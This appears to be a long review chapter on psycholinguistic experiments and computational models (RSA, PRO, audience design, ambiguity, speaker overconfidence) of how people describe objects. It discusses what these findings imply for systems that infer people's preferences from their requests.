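These estimates make sense only with the exponentiated word values. If we put them into the equation as printed, the speaker calls the big red pin "big red" 93 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent with the exponentiated values. The near-zero cost comes from one version of the model, so we shouldn't conclude from it that people find extra words effortless.

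The second experiment dealt with unusual colours. "Banana" fits a yellow banana better than a blue one, so adding "blue" helps a listener who might not think of the blue object as a banana. A separate group of people rated how typical each object was of each phrase. "Banana" scored 0.98 for a yellow banana, 0.66 for a brown one and 0.42 for a blue one. The 61 pairs who described fruit and vegetables mentioned colour more often the less typical the object was. The best model combined the ratings with fixed reliabilities for nouns and colour words and applied no penalty for using words. Its predictions correlated with the descriptions at 0.94.

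Speakers sometimes said just "banana" for a yellow banana even when the display contained another banana, presumably because they expected the listener to think of the typical one. They always mentioned the colour of a blue banana when there was another banana in the display. Similarly, someone who asks for "milk" may want cow's milk in particular and leave out "cow's" because it is the usual kind.

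In the third experiment, the players from the first one chose between broader and narrower nouns, such as "dalmatian", "dog" and "animal". They used the broadest noun less than 2 per cent of the time, although it was sometimes enough to identify the object. The model again used typicality ratings, and its predictions correlated with the choices at 0.86, but this time it needed a penalty for longer words.

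### Models based on preference

Speakers may mention colour simply because they prefer to, however much it helps. *Are we Bayesian referring expression generators?*, by Gatt, van Gompel and colleagues, describes an algorithm of this kind that Dale and Reiter published in 1995. It goes through the target's attributes in a fixed order, includes each one that rules out at least one remaining object, and stops when only the target is left. Suppose a display has a small blue pin, a big blue pin and a big red pin, and colour comes before size. For the small blue pin, "blue" rules out the red pin and "small" rules out the big blue one, which gives "small blue", though "small" alone would have been enough. For the big red pin, "red" rules out both of the others, so the algorithm stops. In displays like this, it always adds redundant colour and never adds redundant size, whereas people are less consistent.

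Van Gompel and colleagues replaced the fixed order with probabilities. In their model, PRO (probabilistic referential overspecification), the speaker first selects a property that identifies the target on its own. If two properties would each do this, the choice depends on which one the speaker prefers. The speaker then sometimes adds another property, with a probability that depends on the preference for that property and on a general eagerness to overspecify (*Conceptualization in reference production*, 2019).

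Gatt and colleagues fitted PRO to data from an experiment first reported in *Non-deterministic attribute selection in reference production* (2011), in which people described one of three objects to a partner. For English speakers, the preference was 0.867 for colour and 0.133 for size, and the eagerness was −0.053. Adding the eagerness to each preference gives the chance of including that property redundantly, which is 0.81 for colour and 0.08 for size. The table compares the models, with figures given as percentages of descriptions. Its last two columns both use graded word values and the equation as printed, with a reliability of 0.8 for size and a cost of 0.12 per word. These two columns differ in the reliability of colour and in α, which is 23 in the first and 27 in the second.

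| Enough to identify the target | Description | English speakers | Fixed order | PRO | Graded, colour 0.99 | Graded, colour 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Colour and size | 80 | 100 | 81 | 80 | 81 |
| Colour | Colour and size | 8 | 0 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Either | Colour and size | 17 | 0 | 18 | 8 | 16 |
| Either | Colour only | 79 | 100 | 80 | 92 | 84 |
| Either | Size only | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

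PRO has only two parameters. If we set them from the first two rows alone, the model predicts 18, 79 and 3 per cent for the other three, very close to what people did. The graded model can nearly match it, but only if we slightly change the reliability of colour, which doubles one of its predictions.

Gatt and colleagues concluded that speakers probably don't choose words by how useful they are, but the rational model they tested could never overspecify because it allowed only one property per description. Models with graded word values don't have this limitation.

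PRO has the opposite weakness. Degen and colleagues point out that its predictions stay the same when the number or colours of the other objects change, although people's descriptions do not. PRO could account for this if the preference for colour were stronger in varied displays, but someone would have to explain why it is stronger there. PRO also relies partly on informativeness, because its speaker starts with a property that singles out the target.

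### Choosing one word at a time

Neither PRO nor the graded model explains why English speakers add colour more often than Spanish speakers, because neither accounts for word order. Cohn-Gordon, Goodman and Potts, in *An Incremental Iterated Response Model of Pragmatics* (2018), address this by modelling a speaker who chooses one word at a time, judging each by its effect on a listener who considers how the phrase could continue. Suppose the display holds a red dress and a blue hat. In English, "red" and "dress" are equally good first words because either singles out the dress. The speaker therefore starts with "red" half the time, and then has to add "dress" to finish the phrase. In Spanish the noun comes first, and after "vestido" the speaker doesn't need to add "rojo".

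Waldon and Degen (2021), in *Modeling cross-linguistic production of referring expressions*, combined this approach with graded word values. Their model predicts more redundant colour than size in English, and less redundancy overall in Spanish. Surprisingly, it also predicts that speakers of a language with the order "pin blue small" will add redundant size more often than redundant colour. This is because, in a word-by-word model, the redundant adjective is usually the later one, since the speaker can add it after the adjective that identifies the object. The later adjective is size in that language, but colour in English, as in "small blue pin".

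Kursat, Waldon and colleagues tested the prediction in *Evaluating models of referring expression production on an emerging sign language*. They had 22 signers of Central Taurus Sign Language, which emerged in a village in southern Turkey within the last half century and has about 30 deaf signers, play a reference game in pairs. The signers put modifiers after the noun 87 per cent of the time, but they still added redundant colour far more often than redundant size, and overspecified about as much as English speakers do. This counts against the prediction, though signing differs from speech in other ways. For example, the language has few signs for colours, and signers often express them by pointing at something nearby, such as clothes or the coloured pencils the researchers provided.

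Kursat and colleagues also fitted four models to the signers' descriptions and to those of 50 English-speaking pairs. The graded model that evaluates whole phrases did better than the one that combines graded values with word-by-word choice, with a Bayes factor (the ratio of how probable the two models make the data) of more than 100. The combined model best explains the difference between English and Spanish, but it does worse than the whole-phrase model on a language whose word order resembles that of Spanish.

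### How easily the theory could fail

All four models correlated with the English descriptions at more than 0.99, including the basic RSA model, which can't make a redundant description more likely than a shorter one that is sufficient. With two kinds of display and three kinds of description, each model had only six average proportions to match, so a high correlation is weak evidence.

The parameter values are a bigger problem for the theory. In the graded model that Kursat and colleagues fitted to English, size words were more reliable than colour words (0.89 against 0.64), the reverse of what Degen and colleagues had found. Redundant size words were rare in this version because the model penalised size words ten times as heavily as colour words. The reliability estimates were uncertain enough to overlap, but the two fitted models explain the same pattern with opposite rankings of reliability.

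More varied displays could help to decide between them. Kursat and colleagues kept the number of objects that shared the target's colour constant, but Degen and colleagues varied it and found that speakers mentioned colour redundantly more often as the other objects' colours differed more. A difference in cost alone cannot explain that result.

If researchers can choose the reliabilities after seeing the descriptions, they can fit almost any preference for one attribute over another. The theory is easier to refute when the values come from another source, as the typicality ratings did, or when the same values have to work for many displays. In the banana experiment, when nothing else shared the target's colour, the model predicted too few descriptions like "yellow" if there was one banana and too many if there were two. Lowering the reliability of nouns would have fixed the first error but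 made the second worse.

The reliability values also conflict between parts of the same paper. To reproduce the effect of varied furniture displays, Degen and colleagues assumed that colour words were more reliable than nouns. They report that redundant colour words almost disappear if nouns are more reliable. Yet in the banana experiment the fitted reliability was 0.998 for nouns and 0.86 for colour words. That model also used typicality ratings, so the two sets of values are not strictly comparable, but reliability doesn't seem to be a fixed property of each kind of word.

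Reliability may reflect how easy a property is to see. Degen and colleagues cite an experiment in which the gap between colour and size disappeared when size differences were obvious and colour differences were slight. If this explanation is right, researchers could measure visibility first and use it to predict the descriptions. Reliability is less likely to reflect how far people agree on when a word applies, because people rate words for materials, such as "wooden", as even more objective than colour words, yet speakers add material words redundantly only about as often as size words.

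### Whether speakers think about the listener

Even if the model passed these tests, this would not show that speakers work out what their listeners need, as Degen and colleagues acknowledge. Their claim is about which descriptions people produce, and people might produce them by habit or through a process that does not involve thinking about a listener.

The literal listener is also much worse at the game than real people. With the reliabilities in the pin example, it would choose the wrong pin a third of the time after hearing "small". Listeners in the first experiment chose the wrong object in 33 of 2,177 rounds, or 1.5 per cent. Redundant words may have prevented some mistakes, but the error rate after "small" alone was probably still far below a third. Degen and colleagues call the literal listener a "dummy component" of the model and expect real listeners to reason about why the speaker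 chose those words. But a speaker who expected this reasoning would have little need to add "blue", because the listener would already understand "small". Reliability might instead represent search effort, which would make the model similar to the search account of redundancy. To test that version, researchers would need to measure how much time each word saves.

All of these models assume that the speaker's only aim is to identify an object. For inferring preferences, it may not matter why the models work if they predict how often people use each word, but this assumption could cause errors. Degen and colleagues suggest that people name the colour of clothes more often than that of geometrical figures because colour matters when they decide what to wear or buy. Their model does not include such goals, although they think it could. If a customer asked for "the blue dress", a system using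 the current model would treat "blue" only as help in finding the dress, even if the customer would refuse any other colour.

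## Experiments on speakers who know more than their listeners

Psychologists distinguish considerate speakers from self-centred ones by hiding an object from the listener and checking whether the speaker's description still depends on it. The results matter for preference inference because people who say what they want nearly always know things their listener does not, such as which options they have already rejected.

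### Horton and Keysar's experiment

Horton and Keysar (1996), in *When do speakers take into account common ground?*, had speakers describe an object that they saw beside another one. In an example from *Audience design*, a University of Edinburgh teaching page, the speaker must describe a big triangle and can also see a small one. Sometimes the listener can see the small triangle too, and needs to hear "the big triangle". At other times only the speaker can see it, so "the triangle" is enough, and "big" makes a comparison with something the listener doesn't know about.

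The speaker sees the same two triangles in both conditions, and *Unconfounding Common Ground* (Keysar, 1997) explains why this is essential. When both people can see the small triangle, a speaker might say "big" because the listener needs the word, or just because there is a small triangle to compare with. An experiment can separate these explanations only if it keeps the speaker's information the same and varies whether the listener shares it. Keysar notes that Brown and Dell (1987) used similar reasoning. Their speakers seemed to include details because the listener needed them, but did the same when the listener already had the information.

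In Horton and Keysar's experiment, speakers with unlimited time said "big" only when the listener could also see the small triangle. When speakers had to start talking quickly, their wording no longer depended on what the listener could see. Horton and Keysar concluded that people first plan what to say from their own knowledge and only afterwards adjust it for the listener. On this account, called monitoring and adjustment, the speaker comes up with "the big triangle" because the speaker can see both triangles. The speaker then checks the phrase against what the listener can see, notices that "big" makes a comparison with a hidden triangle, and drops the word. This check takes time, so a hurried speaker says "the big triangle" without correcting it.

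If speakers considered the listener from the start, haste might make their descriptions clumsier, but it should not remove the difference between the two conditions. The result is weaker evidence for a separate check, because speakers could plan in a single step and still ignore the listener when hurried, if facts about the listener take longer to come to mind than the objects in front of them. Horton himself later developed a memory-based explanation of this kind.

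Gann (2012), in *Toward a Comprehensive Theory of Audience Design*, found some support for late adjustment. Speakers in one of his experiments often had to correct themselves mid-description to take account of information that had just become shared. He also reviewed earlier experiments, and those that found egocentric wording tended to give speakers little time to look at the display or a second mental task to do. Experiments with longer viewing times found more signs that people took account of common ground early. But speakers also let private knowledge affect their wording when they are not in a hurry, and sometimes when they are trying to avoid it, so even a request written at leisure may reflect what only the writer knows.

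### Speakers who try to keep a secret

Wardlow Lane, Groisman and Ferreira (2006), in *Don't Talk About Pink Elephants!*, gave speakers a reason to avoid mentioning what only they could see. The speaker hid one object from the listener and then described another. Both players earned points if the listener found the described object, and the listener could earn more by guessing the hidden one. Half the time, the experimenters told speakers to conceal the hidden object's identity. In the critical rounds, the hidden object had the same shape as the target but a different size. If the listener could see only one triangle, a speaker who called it "the small triangle" revealed that there was a bigger one.

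Speakers gave the hidden object away more often when they were told to conceal it. The usual explanation is that trying to keep something secret makes people think about it more, so it is more likely to affect what they say. Speakers did not mention size in the control rounds, where the hidden object had a different shape but the same size as the target. The size words in the critical rounds were therefore a response to the hidden object, not just a habit of describing size.

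The dissertation *Not saying what's on your mind* describes this study and two later ones, with seven experiments in all. In the second study, Wardlow Lane and Ferreira (2008) made the hidden object more noticeable to the speaker, but also arranged the task so that referring to it could make the listener choose wrongly. For example, if the listener sees a small heart and a medium one, and the speaker also sees a large one, a speaker who compares the medium heart with the large one might call it "the smaller heart". The listener will then choose the small heart. Speakers were still more likely to refer to the hidden object when it was more noticeable, despite this risk.

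The third study presented the task as buying and selling. Sellers who were told to keep the hidden object secret, and offered cash for doing so, revealed it more often than sellers who were not. More motivation therefore didn't help, at least when it directed the speaker's attention to the secret.

These games may exaggerate the problem. Grodner and Adler suggest that competition itself could have made the valuable information more noticeable. Vanlangendonck and colleagues (2013) point out that in some filler rounds of the 2008 experiments, the speaker had to describe an object that the listener could not see. Those rounds gave speakers a good reason to keep hidden objects in mind.

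A listener who understands where the extra word comes from can use it, as participants did when they worked out what the hidden object was from the speaker's choice of adjective. A system that infers preferences could misread such a word. Suppose somebody has been looking at an expensive sofa on another website and then asks for "the cheaper sofa". A system that doesn't know about the first sofa may take "cheaper" as a sign that this person wants to save money, when the word only distinguishes one sofa from the other.

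### How often private knowledge affects the wording

Damen, van der Wijst and colleagues (2018), in *Perspective-Taking in Referential Communication*, tested whether it helps to remind speakers of the listener's view. In each of 40 rounds, pairs of students had four figures on the table between them, and the speaker hid one from the listener. The other three had different shapes, so naming the shape ("the triangle") was always enough to identify the one the speaker meant. The hidden figure differed from the rest in size or colour, and the researchers counted how often speakers mentioned that difference.

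Before each description, one group of speakers had to mark the three figures that the listener could see, a second group had to mark the four that they themselves could see, and a third group did neither. There were 30 pairs in each group. Afterwards, on a scale from 1 to 10, speakers rated how much they had considered the listener's view, and listeners rated how much unnecessary detail they had heard.

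| What speakers marked first | Descriptions that mentioned the difference | Speakers' rating of their own consideration | Listeners' rating of unnecessary detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 5.6 | 1.6 |
| What the listener could see | 45% | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| What they could see themselves | 29% | 7.7 | 2.9 |

Neither reminder significantly changed how often speakers gave these descriptions. Speakers mentioned the difference about as often when the hidden figure had the same shape as the target (43 per cent) as when it had another shape (40 per cent). In earlier experiments, speakers had used more size words when the hidden object had the same shape as the target.

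Of the 90 speakers, 59 kept to one strategy throughout, either mentioning size or colour every time or never using an adjective, so we shouldn't read the figure of 50 per cent as the chance that any given speaker will slip. As in experiments where the listener can see everything, some people seem to add these words out of habit. Damen and colleagues had no rounds in which the hidden figure matched the others in both size and colour, so we can't tell how many of the adjectives speakers would have used anyway. Every pair identified all 40 targets despite the extra words, and listeners reported little redundancy even in the group that produced the most.

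Private knowledge can also lead people to say too little. Hochstein and Barner (2014), in *Shifting ground*, studied this through the choice between "a" and "the". "The monkey" suits a listener who already knows which monkey is meant; otherwise, "a monkey" is the better choice. Each participant picked one stuffed animal from four sets of three, then watched an experimenter act out a story in which the animal found and ate some food. The participant then told the story either to that experimenter or to someone who had not seen any of this.

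Participants used "the" for the first mention of the animal 86 per cent of the time with the experimenter who had acted out the story, and 52 per cent with the newcomer. Many adapted, but about half spoke to the newcomer as if she had been there. The rate was 38 per cent when the newcomer was another participant instead of a member of the laboratory, 40 per cent after a reminder that she did not know which animal the participant had picked, and 52 per cent when participants went to a different room to tell the story. None of these rates differed significantly from the original 52 per cent, although with about 20 people in each group, only a large difference would have been significant.

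Some participants may have used "the" because stories commonly begin that way, and a listener who hears "the monkey ate the banana" can follow what happened. The same slip matters more in a request. Someone who has compared several hotels alone and then asks an assistant to "book the hotel" has left out the detail the assistant needs most, which hotel to book. But "the" shows that the speaker has a particular hotel in mind, so the assistant can ask which one. In the flatmates example, Ben can't tell from Ana's "milk" whether she has a particular milk in mind.

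### Evidence that speakers adapt

Other experiments found that speakers distinguish quite well between knowledge they share with the listener and knowledge they don't. Hochstein and Barner describe work by Heller and colleagues in which speakers tended to use a name alone when the listener knew it, and to add a description when the listener did not. *Spontaneous perspective-taking in real-time language comprehension* (2024) gives an everyday example, the difference between "Charlie" and "my son-in-law, Charlie". The description helps a listener who doesn't know the name, so researchers would miss this adjustment if they treated every unfamiliar name as egocentric and counted it as a failure of audience design.

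Galati and Brennan (2010) had people tell the story of the same cartoon three times, twice to one listener and once to another. Speakers used fewer words and included fewer events and less detail when they retold the story to someone who had already heard it than when they retold it to someone new. Being tired of telling the story would not explain this difference, since it would have affected both retellings. Galati and Brennan point out that speakers can make this adjustment by remembering only whether the listener has heard the story before.

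People make similar broad adjustments outside the laboratory. *Adjustment of speaker's referential expressions to an addressee's likely knowledge* (2015) reviews evidence that people speak differently to children, close friends, people with a foreign accent and people who know a subject well. In its own experiment, speakers gave more information about film characters the listener probably did not know.

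*Taking common ground into account* (2018), a brain-imaging study, used games in which some objects were hidden from the listener. It found that speakers generally took the listener's view into account but sometimes failed to ignore what only they could see. They did slightly worse than speakers in an earlier experiment by the same researchers. One likely reason is that they had to keep switching between describing objects for a listener and describing them for nobody.

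### Memory for who knows what

Horton and Gerrig (2005) later proposed, in *The impact of memory demands on audience design during language production*, that speakers rely on ordinary memory to keep track of what they share with each person. Seeing a friend brings to mind things connected with that friend, including earlier conversations. If you discuss birds only with Oliver, seeing him will remind you of what he knows about them. But if you discuss films with both Oliver and Ned, you may not remember in time which of them has heard about a particular film.

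To test this, they formed 24 groups of three students. One student in each group described picture cards of birds, dogs, fish and frogs to the other two, who took turns in the room. In half the groups, one listener worked with two kinds of animal, such as birds and dogs, and the other listener worked with the other two. In the remaining groups, each listener worked with two cards of every kind, so the speaker had to remember individual pictures. After four rounds with each listener, the speaker described all 16 cards to each listener separately. Each listener had already seen half of these cards.

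Horton and Gerrig then counted how often speakers reworked their earlier description by adding something at the beginning or in the middle. One speaker, for example, changed "the bird with the yellowish underbelly" to "the skinny long bird with the yellowish spotted underbelly". When the two listeners had worked with different kinds of animal, speakers reworked 57 per cent of descriptions for cards that were new to the listener and 35 per cent for familiar ones. When both listeners had worked with every kind, the rates were 44 and 36 per cent. The difference between new and familiar cards shrank from 22 percentage points to 8 when it was harder to remember who had seen what.

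Speakers didn't take more time to make up for the harder task. On average, they began their descriptions after 2.3 seconds in both conditions. They had little reason to wait, because the listener could always ask for more. Clark and Krych (2004) criticise theories such as Horton and Keysar's for leaving out listeners' active role.

Gegg-Harrison, Marsh and Tanenhaus reached a similar conclusion about names. Their experiments suggest that categories help speakers remember which names a partner knows, and that shared experience is also important. If this is right, speakers are most likely to misjudge what a listener knows when they have discussed the same subject with several people. Ana might write "milk" because she thinks she told Ben about her visitor, when she actually told another flatmate. Telling her to be considerate wouldn't help, because she already believes he knows.

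### Weighing two views at once

Another explanation of the mixed results is that people consider their own view and the listener's at the same time. Heller and colleagues developed a model of this kind for listeners in 2016, and Mozuraitis and colleagues developed one for speakers in 2018. Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman (2018), in *The division of labor in communication*, build the idea into the Rational Speech Act (RSA) model by averaging the usefulness of an utterance *u* over the two views:

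$$U(u) = w\,U_{\text{listener's view}}(u) + (1-w)\,U_{\text{own view}}(u)$$

Usefulness is informativeness minus cost, as in the basic model. The weight the speaker gives to the listener's view is *w*. The speaker is completely egocentric when *w* is 0 and considers only the listener's view when *w* is 1.

We can apply this to Horton and Keysar's triangles. Suppose the speaker chooses between "the triangle" and "the big triangle", the extra word reduces usefulness by 0.1, and α (how strictly the speaker maximises usefulness) is 5. The table shows how often the model's speaker says "big".

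| Weight on the listener's view | Listener sees both triangles | Listener sees only the big triangle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 77% |
| 1 | 95% | 38% |

A speaker who gives the two views equal weight adapts to the listener but still mentions the hidden triangle's size contrast most of the time. This kind of model could explain the effect of haste if time pressure moved the weight toward 0. In the last row, the speaker considers only the listener's view and still says "big" 38 per cent of the time because the word takes so little effort, so an unnecessary "big" doesn't prove that a speaker is egocentric.

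Hawkins and colleagues report that giving the two views roughly equal weight explains earlier results better than relying on either alone. Eye-tracking experiments also suggest that people take the other person's view into account from the first moments of processing, which is hard to explain if that view enters only at a later check. Most of that evidence comes from listeners. *Understanding perspective-taking in multiparty conversations* (2025) similarly summarizes research on listeners as showing that common ground makes understanding faster and more accurate, but private knowledge still intrudes occasionally.

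### Sharing the effort with the listener

The weighting model does not say why people would choose one weight over another. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that they balance the chance of being understood against the effort of considering someone else's view:

$$\text{value of } w = P(\text{listener picks the target}) - \beta w$$

The number β is the penalty for that effort. If it is 0.1, giving full attention to the other person's view carries the same penalty as a fall of 10 percentage points in the chance of success. In a simulation with this value, the best weight was 0.33 for the speaker and 0.55 for the listener. The benefit also depends on what the other person does. For example, the speaker can say less if the listener will make allowances for what the speaker can't see.

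The simulation was based on a game in which the listener may see more than the speaker. Suppose a speaker wants to identify a blue checked star, the only star the speaker can see. A curtain hides another object from the speaker but not from the listener. Shape, colour and texture each have four possible values, so there are 64 possible hidden objects, all equally likely. If the listener ignores the curtain and chooses at random among the objects that fit the description, "the star" succeeds 88 per cent of the time, "the blue star" 97 per cent and "the blue checked star" 99 per cent. The speaker would need none of the extra words if the listener remembered that the speaker could not mean the hidden object.

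In an experiment, 83 pairs communicated by typing. When the target's shape was unique among the objects speakers could see, they used 1.25 more words on average if curtains hid part of the display. Without curtains, a visible object with the same shape as the target added only 0.56 words. Speakers were somewhat more likely to mention colour when there were curtains, and much more likely to mention texture, although no hidden object ever had the target's shape.

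The fitted weight on the listener's view was close to 1, not the intermediate value the theory was designed to explain. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the task was too easy for effort to matter. They may be right, but they would need to measure effort separately to show it, because a suitable value of β can explain a high weight as well as a low one.

These speakers look far more considerate than those in the experiments by Wardlow Lane and Damen, but part of the difference comes from how the games are scored. A considerate speaker leaves words out when the speaker sees more than the listener, and adds words when the listener may see more. Someone who gives extra detail whenever anything is hidden would therefore look egocentric in the first game and considerate in the second. Hawkins and colleagues mention a similar strategy as one way speakers might cope when they can't imagine everything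 the listener might see.

A second experiment tested how listeners do when speakers say too little. It repeated a 2003 study by Keysar and others in which listeners moved objects around a grid and could see some that were hidden from the speaker. In one display, both people could see a cassette tape, but only the listener could see a roll of sticky tape. At the critical moments, half the speakers sent the original study's scripted messages, such as an instruction to move "the tape", and the rest wrote their own. Listeners tried to move the hidden object 51 per cent of the time after scripted messages and 20 per cent after unscripted ones. The original study's script therefore made listeners look worse at considering the speaker's view than they are when speakers choose their own words.

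Hawkins and colleagues argue that listeners began with a natural expectation of how much speakers would say, and that the scripted messages fell short of it. But the wording alone may explain much of the difference. Independent judges thought the scripted phrases fitted the hidden object at least as well as the target, and errors were rarer when a phrase fitted the target better. Errors fell from 43 per cent at the first critical moment to 30 per cent at the fourth. Listeners may have learned to expect less from the speaker, or may instead have got used to the curtains, since errors fell with unscripted messages too.

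Even speakers who chose their own words could not always prevent mistakes. Some could see only one thing called tape but wrote "the clear audio cassette tape", which would help a listener who also saw the sticky tape. But speakers describing a brush did not know that the hidden object was a very similar brush, and almost no added detail would have distinguished the two. A customer who asks a travel agent for a quiet hotel without having seen the list of hotels has the same difficulty.

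## Experiments on ambiguity, overconfidence and feedback

The speakers who failed to specify which of two brushes they meant could not see the second brush, because a curtain hid it. But people also leave out what a listener needs when everything relevant is in plain view. Speakers often notice only one meaning of a phrase that has two, and may go on believing that their message was clear.

### Which ambiguities speakers notice

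Ferreira, Slevc and Rogers (2005), in *How do speakers avoid ambiguous linguistic expressions?*, had people describe one picture in a display to a partner. In some displays the target was a bat (the animal) and another picture showed a baseball bat, so "the bat" fitted both. According to Wasow's review, speakers added a clarifying word, as in "flying bat", only about 60 per cent of the time. When the display held two flying bats of different sizes, they made clear which one they meant 99 per cent of the time.

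"The bat" is ambiguous both in a display with two animals of the same kind and in one with an animal and a baseball bat. Speakers can see the ambiguity in the first display because the animals look alike. In the second, they notice it only by thinking of the word for the baseball bat. Speakers were no better at avoiding this ambiguity when they knew they would have to describe the baseball bat next. After calling the animal "the bat", however, they consistently avoided using the same word for the baseball bat. They caught the ambiguity after producing it, which is too late for someone who sends a single request.

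The 99 per cent figure agrees with the reference games, where speakers almost always made clear which of two similar objects they meant. People follow the first part of Grice's maxim well when the alternatives are similar and in front of them.

Speakers pay even less attention to grammatical ambiguity. A listener who hears "I believe you are wrong" could briefly take "I believe you" as the whole message. Adding "that" after "believe" prevents this. "I believe he is wrong" isn't ambiguous in this way, because the shorter message would be "I believe him". Speakers who wanted to help listeners would therefore add "that" more often before "you" than before "he". Ferreira and his collaborators found no such difference, either in experiments or in collections of real language.

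In *Avoid Ambiguity! (If You Can)* (2006), Ferreira told people to make sentences easier to understand by including or omitting "that was". A reader who sees "the team defeated in the Super Bowl" may at first think the team did the defeating. Participants added "that was" more often when an adjective made this mistake plausible, as in "the winning team defeated", than when it did not, as in "the losing team defeated". But they did the same with "beaten", even though "the team beaten" has only one reading. They responded to the adjective's meaning without considering whether the grammar allowed a second reading.

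Wasow reviews similar results for the order of phrases. In "The foundation gave Grant's letters to Lincoln to a museum", the listener may briefly think that Lincoln received the letters. Speakers can avoid this by mentioning the museum first. Arnold, Wasow and others found that people did this less often for these sentences than for sentences with "letters about Lincoln", where neither order is misleading. Wasow also examined about 1,200 phrases from published and edited writing, and found that the relative length of the phrases had a significant effect on the order writers chose, but ambiguity by itself did not.

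Haywood and others did find that speakers avoided ambiguity to some extent. Their participants told a partner how to move pictures, for instance a penguin in a cup. They said "the penguin that's in the cup" 10 per cent more often when the display allowed a second reading of "the penguin in the cup". Hearing the partner use "that's" in the previous instruction had a larger effect, of 28 per cent.

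Most of these ambiguities disappear by the end of the sentence, so speakers have little reason to prevent them. The studies show that people don't routinely check their grammar for second readings, but they don't show that people would ignore an ambiguity that mattered. The bat experiment is better evidence that they would, because nothing later in the description made clear which bat the speaker meant.

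Ambiguity can also be useful. Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011), in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, argue that any efficient language will be ambiguous as long as context tells listeners something about the meaning, because speakers can then leave out what the context supplies. Wasow connects this to the second part of Grice's maxim. He mentions a computer system that found 455 grammatical analyses of a one-line request for sales figures, which a person would understand without noticing the alternatives. The efficiency argument depends on the listener having the same context as the speaker. When Ana writes "milk", her visitor is part of the context for her but not for Ben.

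### Why the other meaning stays hidden

Wasow gave his students a riddle. A boat full of people goes under a bridge, and when it comes out there is "not a single person" on board, although nobody has left it. Only one student in more than a hundred realised that everyone on the boat was married. The others knew that "single" can mean unmarried and that they were looking for a trick, but they had already taken the phrase to mean "nobody".

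Somebody who knows what a message is supposed to mean is even less likely to see it differently. Keysar (1998), in *Language Users as Problem Solvers*, describes experiments that he and Bridget Bly ran with idioms people no longer use. Some participants learned that "the goose hangs high" means that the future looks promising, and others that it looks gloomy. Each group thought the meaning they had learned made more sense and expected an uninformed person to choose it.

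The essay *Illusion of Transparency* describes a related experiment from 1994. In both versions of the story, Mark goes to a restaurant that June recommended and leaves her a message calling the dinner "marvelous, just marvelous". June knows nothing else about the meal. Of the participants who knew that Mark had eaten badly, 59 per cent expected June to take the message as sarcastic, compared with 3 per cent of those who knew that he had eaten well.

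Participants may have assumed that Mark's tone of voice would give him away. But people also misjudge how much tone contributes. Keysar (2008), in *Egocentric processes in communication and miscommunication*, reports work by Kruger and others in which people tried to convey sarcasm or sincerity by voice and by email. They succeeded much more often by voice, but expected to do equally well in both. A writer rereading an email can hear the intended tone, but the recipient sees only the words. Similarly, rereading "milk" would not help Ana, because she would still have the visitor in mind.

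### How often speakers expect to be understood

Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, measured the error directly. In each of 40 pairs, the speaker read out 16 ambiguous sentences, trying to convey a particular meaning of each by how they said it. Twelve were grammatically ambiguous, such as "Angela killed the man with the gun", where either of them might have had the gun. The other four contained an ambiguous word. After each sentence, the speaker turned away so as not to see the listener's face, then indicated which meaning they thought the listener had understood.

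Speakers thought they had succeeded 72 per cent of the time, but listeners chose the intended meaning 61 per cent of the time. Speakers mostly erred by overestimating their success. They believed the sentence had worked in 46 per cent of the cases where the listener misunderstood, and suspected a failure in 12 per cent of the cases where the listener understood. These totals imply that speakers who thought they had succeeded were wrong about a quarter of the time, not about half the time, as some accounts state, including one in the student newspaper Chicago Maroon and Keysar's own later chapter.

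Another 37 people heard recordings of the speakers after learning what each sentence was supposed to mean. They estimated that listeners had understood 56 per cent of the sentences, a little less than the true figure. These overhearers also knew the intended meanings, so that knowledge can't fully explain the speakers' overconfidence. Keysar suggests that speakers also know which pauses and stresses they have put in, and so hear them as clearer than they are, and that the effort of speaking may leave less attention for judging the result. These explanations are hard to reconcile with the idiom experiments, where people who had only learned a meaning, without saying anything, thought it was obvious. Still, the overhearers' results suggest that someone else who knows what you want may judge the clarity of your message better than you do.

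The form of the question could have exaggerated the gap. If a speaker correctly believed that each sentence had a 61 per cent chance of being understood, the best answer for every sentence would be that the listener had understood, so the speaker would appear to expect success 100 per cent of the time. But the overhearers also had to choose one meaning for each sentence, and they did not overestimate. Later experiments that asked speakers for the total number of sentences understood also found overestimation.

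The researchers chose the sentences for their ambiguity, so the 39 per cent failure rate doesn't measure how often people misunderstand ordinary talk. Speakers also had to use the given words, whereas in real life they could say that Angela used a gun. Keysar argues that everyday overconfidence is probably worse, because his speakers knew about both meanings in advance and people in conversation usually do not. That warning may have made his speakers less confident, but listeners also get more help from context in everyday conversation, and we can't tell from the experiment how the two differences balance out.

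The warning seems to have helped with ambiguous words. In Schonwald's news report *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, Henly explains that speakers overestimated their clarity less with these than with ambiguous grammar, apparently because they realised that tone of voice can't show which meaning of "letter" they intend. The speakers in the bat experiment, who had no warning, often failed to notice that a word was ambiguous. Once people know about a second meaning, they can judge fairly well whether their words exclude it.

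### Friends, spouses and foreign listeners

People expect those who know them well to understand them better. Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2011) tested this in *The closeness-communication bias* with 30 pairs of students who knew each other well and 24 married couples. Two pairs at a time sat in a circle facing outward. Each person in turn said ten phrases, trying to convey one of four possible meanings with each. The possible meanings of "What have you been up to?", for example, included concern for someone's wellbeing and suspicion of an affair. The speaker then guessed how many of the ten phrases each listener had understood.

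Speakers overestimated how well all listeners understood them, but more so with a friend or spouse than with strangers. They expected friends and spouses to do much better than strangers, but friends did only marginally better, and spouses, married for 14 years on average, did not do significantly better. Confidence was unrelated to accuracy for both speakers and listeners. The researchers believe that people make less effort to consider another person's view when they assume it resembles their own.

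This test gave spouses little chance to use what they knew about each other, because the experimenters had assigned the meaning of each phrase. The analysis of married couples also included only 12 groups, too few to rule out a small advantage. Savitsky and colleagues accept that friends may communicate very well on subjects they know together, as a chef and a sous-chef do in their kitchen. They see the danger in unfamiliar subjects, where people assume they understand each other just as well without having built up that understanding. Ana may have good reason to expect Ben to know which bread she likes, but that doesn't mean he can guess what her visitor drinks.

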